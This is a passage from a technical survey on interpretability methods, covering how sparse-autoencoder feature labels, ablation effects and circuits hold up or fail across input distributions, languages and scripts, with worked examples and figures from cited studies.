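where $f(t)$ is the activation and $H(t)$ is the text's average cross-entropy per token, which is higher the less probable the text is according to a language model. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much activation the search will give up for a more natural text. Since the best weight differs between components, the algorithm keeps eight texts, each with its own $\lambda$, and a researcher can choose among the results.

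Some of the texts it found for the "example" neuron show the trade-off:

| End of the text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| (ie example, if | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| for EX'd example | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| KKril%). example, | 8.2 | 10.2 |

Passages of the same length from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as ordinary text. The second text therefore counts as ordinary, although a corpus would rarely contain "ie example". The search also found that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple".

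The search finds weaker matches under this constraint. Thompson and colleagues also optimised texts for 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the optimised texts beat the best matches in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When cross-entropy had to be below 6, the best matches from the Pile were slightly better.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for 205 SAE features. Three versions of the constrained search produced higher activations than the strongest corpus examples for about 95% of the features compared. However, the searches allowed a cross-entropy of up to 9, which is far outside ordinary text by the standard of Thompson and colleagues. SAE features may also be easier targets than random directions.

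The constrained search exposed a misleading label for one feature, which fired mostly on the number "1". The optimised texts activated this feature strongly, but GPT-4o failed to write a text that activated it strongly, even with Neuronpedia's description and the top corpus examples.

Cardoso and colleagues question whether the constraint makes the results easier to understand. For a set of features that were mostly hard to activate, a stronger penalty on cross-entropy led to lower activations. Three raters then scored how clearly they could see each feature's pattern in the optimised texts, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference to their scores. However, the raters had a description of the feature and its top corpus examples, so they were looking for a pattern they already knew. They did not judge whether anyone might write the texts, so this result doesn't remove the main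 reason for the constraint.

Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of naturalness. Graham and colleagues warn that it favours generic sentences and repeated words, and that it depends on which language model calculates it. It also doesn't measure how common an exception is. At the Pile's average cross-entropy of 3.7 per token, a 12-token passage has a probability of about 5 in 100 billion billion, so nearly every specific passage is extremely rare, even if it looks ordinary.

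How much an exception matters depends on how common that kind of text is. A researcher has to estimate this from a random sample of the reference distribution. If 0.2% of the assistant's messages are game guides and the feature fires on 30% of those, the guides cause 600 false alarms per million messages.

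## Checking whether a label holds on unfamiliar inputs

People and language models write labels after reading perhaps a few dozen passages, but a label covers every input that fits its words. The label "tax evasion" implies that the feature will fire on a confession to tax evasion written in Spanish and not on a recipe, even if the labelling passages included neither. This prediction is wrong if the feature stays inactive when the concept is present or fires when it is absent.

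A feature's misses on a new kind of input are much harder to notice than its false firings, which turn up among the alarms, as with the pasted invoices in the earlier example. Suppose the finance assistant, where one message in a hundred mentions tax evasion, opens to Spanish speakers. They soon send a fifth of the messages about tax evasion, and the feature misses all of theirs. Of every million messages, 10,000 mention tax evasion, and the feature fires on 7,200 of these instead of 9,000. It still fires falsely on about 990 others, so its PPV drops only from 90% to 88%. Someone who reads only the alarms will never see the 2,000 Spanish messages about tax evasion.

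An input may be unfamiliar because it is rare in the text used to write the label, in the SAE's training data or in the model's own training data. Chat messages, for instance, may be rare in the web text used to write a label but common in the SAE's training data. The remedy depends on which of these datasets has too few such inputs.

### One sentence in four forms

To measure how often a component fails to respond to inputs its label covers, a researcher needs inputs that keep their meaning while their form changes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, drawn about equally from news, educational and travel writing. Karne had four versions of each sentence: English, Russian, and Serbian in both its Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, which a program can convert between without losing anything.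 A language model also wrote paraphrases, and native speakers corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

Karne ran the sentences through Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired at the last token. To enter the test, a feature had to meet two conditions:

1. It fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, which differ in language, alphabet and wording.
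2. Its label on Neuronpedia, written by Claude Sonnet, described content, such as "diseases and conditions", and not a language or a kind of character.

A label about content predicts that the feature will fire on every version of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of feature–sentence pairs for which it did not:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
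|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "airport" fired on three versions of a sentence about Timbuktu and its airport but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version, an exception that the label doesn't indicate.

Karne also tested the features on unrelated sentences of similar length. At layer 53, the features fired 92.7% of the time on matching content in English and 5.5% of the time on unrelated sentences, a ratio of about 17. In Serbian Cyrillic, the rates were 65.4% and 3.7%, a ratio of about 18. These ratios are rough because the rates for unrelated sentences are uncertain, but they suggest that a firing is about as informative in either language. A failure to fire is less informative in Serbian Cyrillic, where it divides the odds that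 the content is present by less than 3, compared with about 13 in English.

The comparison between the two alphabets is the most convincing part of the experiment because the two Serbian versions have the same words in the same order, so any gap between them must come from the written form. A gap between English and Serbian might come from differences in grammar or from nuances lost in translation. There was hardly any gap between the alphabets at layer 16, but at layer 53 the miss rate was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). The gap also widened with depth in two smaller Gemma models. In the smallest, which has a billion parameters, late-layer features missed 49% of the Latin versions and 58% of the Cyrillic ones.

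Changing the script also changes how the model splits a sentence into tokens. The sentences averaged 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how many active features the two versions shared. However, that calculation averaged over all layers and included all active features, so tokenisation could still matter more for the labelled features at layer 53.

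### How much of this is the label's fault

Karne examined 60 of the misses by hand. The label described the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other 42%, not firing was consistent with the label, and the label was instead wrong about the English and Russian versions, where the feature had fired without the concept. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators who were unsure what prisoners wanted.

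The miss rates therefore measure how consistently a feature responds to the same content, which is not quite its sensitivity to the concept in its label. To measure that sensitivity, Karne would also have to check how often the concept was present when the feature fired. The results were much the same without the filter for content labels, and also with labels from a different language model.

The selection favours English and Russian. Some features will have barely fired on the two sentences used to select them and are likely to miss other versions. This affects the English paraphrases and Russian originals least, because they are closest to the selection sentences, so Karne treats the excess of misses in Serbian as an upper bound. The selection does not bias the ratio between the two alphabets, since neither Serbian version was used in it.

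A miss matters to someone monitoring the feature, but the model may still represent the content well. Karne suggests that a more general feature may fire instead, much as in the absorption that Tian and colleagues describe. Karne also read only the last token, so a feature that fired on the word for "airport" but not on the last token counts as a miss, although an alarm that monitors every token would have caught it.

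Karne attributes the pattern to how much of each kind of text was in the training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of the pages in recent samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and under 0.3% for Serbian. A 2016 estimate put about 70% of online Serbian in Latin script. The miss rates rise as the text gets rarer. But Karne inferred this explanation from four forms of text, without the actual proportions in Gemma's training data. The SAE's training data might also have contained little Serbian, so the SAE could represent Cyrillic text badly even if the model processes it well. A change of subject may do less harm than a change of language, since Jiang and colleagues found fairly stable F1 scores across chats, web text and biology abstracts.

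### Inputs outside the training data

The geometry of an SAE helps explain why its features can behave unexpectedly on new inputs. In the simplest type, the activation of feature $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c_i$ come from training. The feature fires on every activation vector on one side of a flat boundary, however far from the training data it lies. Training adjusts the boundary to reconstruct the vectors it has, and nothing makes the boundary follow a concept where there are none.

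In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested feature-based class detectors on unfamiliar inputs. Using image vectors from ten classes of photograph, they represented each class by a set of features and counted the class as detected when all of them fired. They then added artificial vectors that lay outside the region occupied by the photographs. Only 2.2% of these fell inside the regions for the ten classes. However, as they gave the artificial vectors more weight when choosing features, errors on the real photographs rose from 4.1% to 6.6%. For comparison, if the ten classes are equally common, a detector that never fires would misclassify 10% of photographs. The artificial vectors may have been easy to reject because they pointed in random directions, whereas real unfamiliar images might lie closer to the known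 classes.

In another experiment, the team removed one class, a fish called the tench, from the SAE's training data. The best combination of the remaining features seldom fired on anything but tench (PPV 0.94), but it missed about two in five tench (sensitivity 0.61). A low rate of false firings on new inputs therefore doesn't show that a feature will detect a new form of its concept.

Assuming the ten classes were equally common in the test, the same error rates would give a PPV of only about 12% in a collection where one photograph in a thousand shows a tench. The 0.61 is also optimistic in one respect, because the researchers used labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination, and someone who had not anticipated the class would not know which features to combine.

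False firings can be more frequent on other kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) labelled the features of an image classifier from the 25 training images that most activated each one. A language model then judged whether the labels of the three most active features in each layer fitted new images. The labels fitted less often when the images were of unfamiliar subjects, or were corrupted or unusual versions of familiar ones, and the difference was larger in later layers.

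The type of SAE probably contributed. Karmacharya and colleagues used a top-k SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each input and sets the rest to zero. A top-k SAE trained on everyday photographs will still activate about as many features as usual on a chest X-ray, whether or not any of their labels fit. It can also set a relevant feature to zero because other features score higher.

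*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE features did better on out-of-distribution images than classifiers built on the original vectors. This does not show that any single feature's label holds on those images, because a classifier can compensate for one unreliable feature with others.

### A label that held on chat data

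In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) looked for features that fire when a model makes up details while answering from supplied documents. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked such errors. GPT-5 labelled feature 22790 in Llama 3.1 8B "unsupported numeric/time specifics" after reading 24 cases. In one case, the answer included "at the age of 34" although the source gave no age, and the feature fired before the number.

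The team then ran 10,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations, through the model and inspected the strongest activations. The conversations were more varied than RAGTruth and included German text, but the feature still fired just before the model gave a number or date that it had probably made up. In one conversation, the model summarised a medical consultation and wrote that the patient had been ill "for the past two days".

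This is encouraging, but the strongest activations don't show whether the feature missed some made-up numbers, or how often it activates at lower strengths when there are none. The conversations weren't used to write the label, but the SAE had been trained on them.

The numerical test used RAGTruth again. GPT-5 saw only the label and predicted how strongly the feature would fire in 24 new cases. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.67. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.85, because there were so few cases. A third of the cases also came from the strongest activations, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than on a random sample.

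Some signs of made-up details seem specific to one task. Xiong and colleagues built detectors of such details from many features of Llama 2 7B. A detector trained on texts written from data tables had an AUC of 0.85 on that task but only 0.54 on summaries, barely better than chance. But a detector trained on summaries reached 0.83 on question answering.

### Diagnosing a surprising activation

When a feature fires or stays silent against its label, there are three main explanations to test.

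| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is too narrow or too broad | New matched examples | The feature fires on a whole class that the label leaves out, or misses a class that it includes |
| The feature responds to a cue that usually accompanies the concept | Remove the cue but keep the concept, then do the reverse | The activation follows the cue |
| The SAE is reading activity unlike its training data | Reconstruction error | The error is much higher than on ordinary text |

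**Reconstruction error** is the easiest to check because it needs no new text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs for specialised domains, uses two measures. One is the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. The other, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 3, and rises to 11 when zeros replace the vector. If the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4, the SAE recovers (11 − 3.4) / (11 − 3) = 95%. If it is 5 on unfamiliar text, the SAE recovers only 75%.

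A high reconstruction error means that the SAE lacks features for something in the text, but doesn't identify what is missing. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) addresses this by training a second SAE on the first one's errors in the new domain. A researcher can also train a simple classifier to detect the concept from the original activations. If the classifier detects the concept where the feature doesn't, the activations contain the information but the feature doesn't capture it.

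Removing the cue that a label names works best when everything else stays the same. Xiong and colleagues tested feature 37877 this way. It was labelled as firing on precise numbers that the supplied documents don't support. A model had written that eligibility for a military medal began on January 1, 2021, but its source gave no year. The researchers kept the answer fixed and edited the source. When they added "2023", the answer was still wrong and the feature stayed highly active. When they added "2021", the answer became correct and the activation dropped sharply. The date in the answer was the same throughout, so the feature was not simply responding to dates. In a question-answering example, the activation also dropped when they deleted the source, so the label should be limited to answers based on a supplied text.

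**New matched examples** show how broadly a label applies. They should come from outside the original dataset, because neuron 221 in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning within each corpus, but that meaning changed between corpora. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question from the information given. They selected features using 2,000 questions about short passages, and the best were right about 80% of the time on other questions from the same dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Several also worked on equations with missing variables, but the selected features did badly on a set of yes/no questions. Other features, which the original search had missed, did work on those questions. The label "answerable question" would therefore have been too broad for the selected features.

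An ordinary held-out test can also miss that a label is too narrow. Zhang and colleagues studied features that fire on words beginning with a given letter in Gemma 2 2B. One feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A language model's description of this feature had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out examples sampled in fixed numbers from each group, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

### From a surprise to a label with a range

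Suppose the tax evasion feature fires on a message in which a user of the finance assistant says they claimed housing benefit and "didn't declare" some savings. The user is describing benefit fraud, not tax evasion. The SAE's reconstruction explains 74% of the variance on the message, within the usual range of 65% to 80% for English messages, so there is no sign that the SAE is at fault.

The word "declare" is an obvious cue, because it is common in messages about tax. The operator therefore writes several groups of 40 messages, some to test the word and some to test a wider label:

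| Messages | Firings out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Hiding savings from the benefits office, with "declare" | 36 |
| The same messages, reworded without "declare" | 34 |
| Harmless messages with "declare", such as declaring a dividend | 1 |
| Honest benefit claims, matched to the first group | 2 |
| Hiding money from a spouse | 3 |
| The first group translated into Spanish | 20 |

Removing the word barely affects the feature, which rarely fires on the word alone. The feature distinguishes fraudulent claims from honest ones and seldom fires when someone hides money from a spouse. The label "tax evasion" was too narrow. The feature misses half the Spanish messages, but the SAE may be partly responsible, since its reconstruction explains only 52% of the variance in Spanish.

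The operator replaces the label with this one:

*Hiding income or assets from a tax or benefits office, in English messages to the finance assistant. Sensitivity about 90% on test messages about benefits (95% interval 77% to 96%), and about 50% when translated into Spanish (35% to 65%). Not tested in other languages or on pasted documents.*

The new label also changes the PPV. If 500 messages per million are about benefit fraud, the feature fires on about 450 of them. Those firings were among the 990 counted as false under the old label, but they are correct under the new one, so the PPV rises from 90% to about 95%. For an operator who wants to find only tax evasion, the PPV is still 90%.

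Applying a range requires recognising when an input falls outside it. This is easy for a language but harder for an unfamiliar kind of document. Karmacharya and colleagues propose an automatic check for images, which compares the active features with their average pattern for the class the network predicts. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the check also accepted an average of 26% of images of unfamiliar subjects, and 84% in the hardest collection.

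## How the choice of inputs changes a component's apparent causal role

Researchers use ablation to test whether a component's activity affects what the model writes. They run the model on an input, replace the component's activation with another value, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This provides causal evidence that a record of the component's activations can't. But researchers nearly always report an average over many inputs, and they have to choose those inputs too.

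### Two distributions in one average

Let $L(x)$ be the model's prediction loss on input $x$, and $L(x \mid a \leftarrow a(x'))$ the loss when the component's activation on another input, $x'$, replaces its activation on $x$. The average ablation effect is

$$\Delta(D, R) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; x' \sim R}\big[\,L(x \mid a \leftarrow a(x')) - L(x)\,\big]$$

where $D$ supplies the inputs under test and $R$ supplies the replacement values.

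Suppose that ablating a component raises the model's loss by 2 nats on 1% of broad text and has no effect on the rest. (A 2-nat increase on a token cuts the probability of the correct token to about a seventh.) The average increase is 0.02 nats on broad text, but 1 nat on a test set where half the inputs are of the kind that the ablation affects. If ablating a second component raised the loss by 0.05 nats on every input, that component would rank above the first on broad text and far below it on the test set.

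The choice of $R$ is easier to overlook. The simplest replacement value is zero, but later parts of the model may rely on the component's usual output, so a zero can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages instead. An average over $R$ removes only the information that varies within $R$. Suppose the invented tax evasion feature has an activation of 10 whenever it fires. Its average over web text is about 0.01, so replacing 10 with this average removes almost all of the activation. Its average over messages that all mention tax evasion is 9, so replacing 10 with 9 changes very little, and the researcher may conclude that the feature does nothing.

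Wang and colleagues had to avoid this problem when they studied how GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and then "John gave a drink to" someone. The answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Every sentence of this type repeats a name, so averages over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They instead averaged over similar sentences with three different names.

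### Attention head 10.7

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the output and measured the gap between the scores of the correct and the wrong name. Replacing head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) widened the gap, so the head had been lowering the correct name's score relative to the wrong name's. The head attended to names and lowered their scores. Wang and colleagues called it and a similar head, 11.10, "Negative Name Mover Heads", and speculated that such heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

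McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They described a more general process:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's score.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and head 10.7 makes "war" more likely by lowering the score of "love". In the sentence about Mary and John, head 10.7 also lowers the score of "Mary", which other heads copy, but here the copied word is correct.

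Whether the head helps therefore depends on how often copying gives the right answer. Suppose the head lowers the loss by 0.1 nats when the copied token is wrong and raises it by 0.1 nats when the copied token is right. If copying is right 40% of the time, ablating the head raises the average loss by 0.02 nats. If copying is right 99% of the time, ablation lowers the average loss by 0.098 nats. McDougall and colleagues found that the head reduced the average loss on OpenWebText, but raised the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowered it.

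The two descriptions are consistent about what the head computes, and the broader one includes the narrower one. Copy suppression predicts the result on Wang and colleagues' sentences, but those sentences could not have shown that the head also acts on words other than names. "Negative" is misleading as a general description because it fits only inputs where copying is right. Repeated sequences of random tokens had suggested yet another role. On these inputs, some heads lower the score of the token that came next the first time, and head 10.7 does this more than any other head in GPT-2 Small.

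To measure how much of the head's effect their account covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression from the head's direct contribution to the output. They compared the resulting change in predictions with the change from ablating the whole direct contribution. If the first change is 23.1% as large as the second, copy suppression explains the other 76.9% of the direct effect.

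| Measure, on OpenWebText | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in predictions (KL divergence) | 76.9% |
| The same, for the 1% of tokens where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Change in loss, letting gains and losses cancel | 82% |
| Size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. McDougall and colleagues think the 45% is low because the head is not very useful on many tokens. The account is therefore strongest where the head has large effects. Similar tests also recovered more than half the effect of many other heads, so 76.9% should not be compared with a baseline of zero. The figures are averages over ordinary web text and could differ for computer code.

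### When other components compensate

An ablation also changes what later components do. Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, and the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. McDougall and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the compensation in this setting. Those two heads have much less to suppress once the copying heads stop predicting "Mary".

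This form of compensation is possible only on inputs where the ablated component was helping to copy a word, so its size must depend on the inputs. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda that also found the amount of compensation varied across inputs. Suppose a component contributes 2 nats on every input, but when it is ablated, other components restore 1.8 nats on one kind of input. Its average measured effect is 0.38 nats if that kind makes up 90% of the test set, and 1.82 nats if it makes up 10%. A researcher can remove the compensation by holding later components at their original activations, but this also removes any effect the component normally has through them.

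### Selectivity and importance

A component that is selective for a rare concept usually looks unimportant on broad text. In an earlier example, each correct firing of the tax feature reduced the model's prediction error by 0.5 units and each false one increased it by 0.01. Ablating the feature raises prediction error by about 35 units per million web passages, or 0.000035 per passage. On passages that mention tax evasion, the increase is 0.45 per passage. A ranking by average effect on web text would put the feature near the bottom, however selective it is.

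Rarity is not the only reason why selectivity can be a poor guide to importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained image classifiers while rewarding or penalising selectivity. Their index for a unit is

$$\frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

where $m_1$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $m_2$ is its average on the other classes. In one network, they cut the average index by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing it lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

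These results show that image classifiers can work without selective units, but the selective units in an ordinary network may still matter, because the network trained with the penalty may have learned a different solution. Ablation studies of ordinary networks have given conflicting results, and averaging accuracy across classes may explain part of the conflict. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which ablating a selective unit reduced accuracy on specific classes, though not always on the class the unit was selective for. Accuracy on other classes rose, which often left overall accuracy unchanged and hid the unit's effect.

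### Testing a circuit on its worst inputs

Averaging over inputs causes the same problem for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers think produce a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model's output stays the same. A circuit can preserve the output on average but fail to do so on an uncommon kind of input.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in three published circuits. For each, they combined 1,000 test inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on all million pairs.

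| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The sentences on which the name circuit did worst often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The year circuit did better, giving the same most likely answer as the full model even on its ten worst pairs.

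The replacement values partly caused the Python circuit's failures. Seven of its ten worst pairs shared one replacement input, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" although the test input didn't contain it. The pairing was also harsher than in the original name dataset, where test and replacement sentences differed only in their names. A circuit's worst case therefore depends on the choice of $D$ and $R$.

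About 1,050 independent inputs are enough to give the sample's 99.5th percentile a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. But no sample can reveal failures on inputs that the distribution leaves out. The name dataset had only eight objects, for example, and a ninth might have given a worse result than the necklace did.

An extreme score can also come from the measure itself. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined a common score that divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's. If the model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.76, the ratio is 0.95, close to the ideal of 1. If they change by 0.02 and 0.06, the ratio is 3, although the circuit is again off by 0.04. Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores often arise this way, on inputs where the model's own behaviour is weak.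 KL divergence is not such a ratio, so their argument doesn't explain the failures on romantic objects.

### Circuits found on one set of prompts

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, making 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in which box. A circuit for recalling the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on that variant, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth.

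A mixed set of prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues ran a standard circuit search on a dataset of half addition and half box questions. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means a full match to the model. Circuits found on one task alone did badly on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two, so its high scores were not evidence that the model uses a single mechanism for both tasks.

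Comparing circuits by their parts gives weaker evidence, because circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small whose circuits shared almost no connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the name task, and in GPT-2 Small these circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names.

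Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence that different inputs can yield different circuits even when a model uses the same mechanism. They had five models copy sequences of common or rare tokens and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on equally common tokens gave different circuits. The tests can detect different mechanisms, since they did so in small models trained to follow two different rules. Changing a template alters the input more than using rarer words does, so Wu and colleagues may still be right that their templates involve different mechanisms. Showing this would require running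 each template's circuit on the other's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did.

Some circuits carry over to other kinds of input. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that works on other templates, new words and natural sentences, but not when an adverb comes just before the verb. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models almost always fail an arithmetic problem written in words if they don't use the circuit they use for numerals, though using it doesn't guarantee success.

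### Reading weights instead of activations

A model's weights are the same for every input, so a description based on weights alone might avoid the need to choose an input distribution. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried this on SAE features. They compared the direction a feature adds to the model's activity with the vector for each output token to list the tokens the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". They counted a feature as predicting a coherent set of tokens if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect was concentrated on few tokens.

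About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models passed, and a fifth of those in Llama 3.1 8B. These shares depend heavily on how strict the three criteria are:

| Criteria | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest tested | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| Liu and Deng's choice | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Strictest tested | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The pattern across layers was much more stable than the totals. In Llama, for example, almost no features in the first layers passed, compared with more than half in the last.

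Liu and Deng then checked the predictions by ablation. Removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a similar-sized feature that had failed. This is good evidence that the weights identify which token a feature affects. However, Liu and Deng ran each test on the text that most activates the feature according to Neuronpedia, so the numbers are effects at maximum activation, not averages over any natural distribution.

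Input statistics also affect how features interact. The model rescales its whole activation vector before later layers read it, so one feature's effect depends on which others are active. Liu and Deng rescaled each feature separately, and acknowledge that measuring the resulting error would require running the model on a corpus. They also used the model's weights to predict which features attract attention from which others. In a real text, the strength of this attraction depends on both features' activations. Their calculation also has all 16,384 or more features compete at once, while only a few hundred may be active in a real text.

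For head 10.7, the effect of attending to a token is easier to read from the weights than where the head attends. From the weights alone, McDougall and colleagues predicted that when the head attends to a token, that token will be among the ten it suppresses most, for 84.7% of the vocabulary. On real text, this was true in 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. When they calculated the head's attention only from how strongly the model was already predicting each token, they recovered 25% of the head's effect. They reached 61% by grouping related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, but the fitting required data.

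A researcher might see from the weights that the tax feature makes the word "undeclared" more likely when it fires. The feature's average effect also depends on how often and how strongly it fires, and the researcher has to run the model on a sample of text to learn that.
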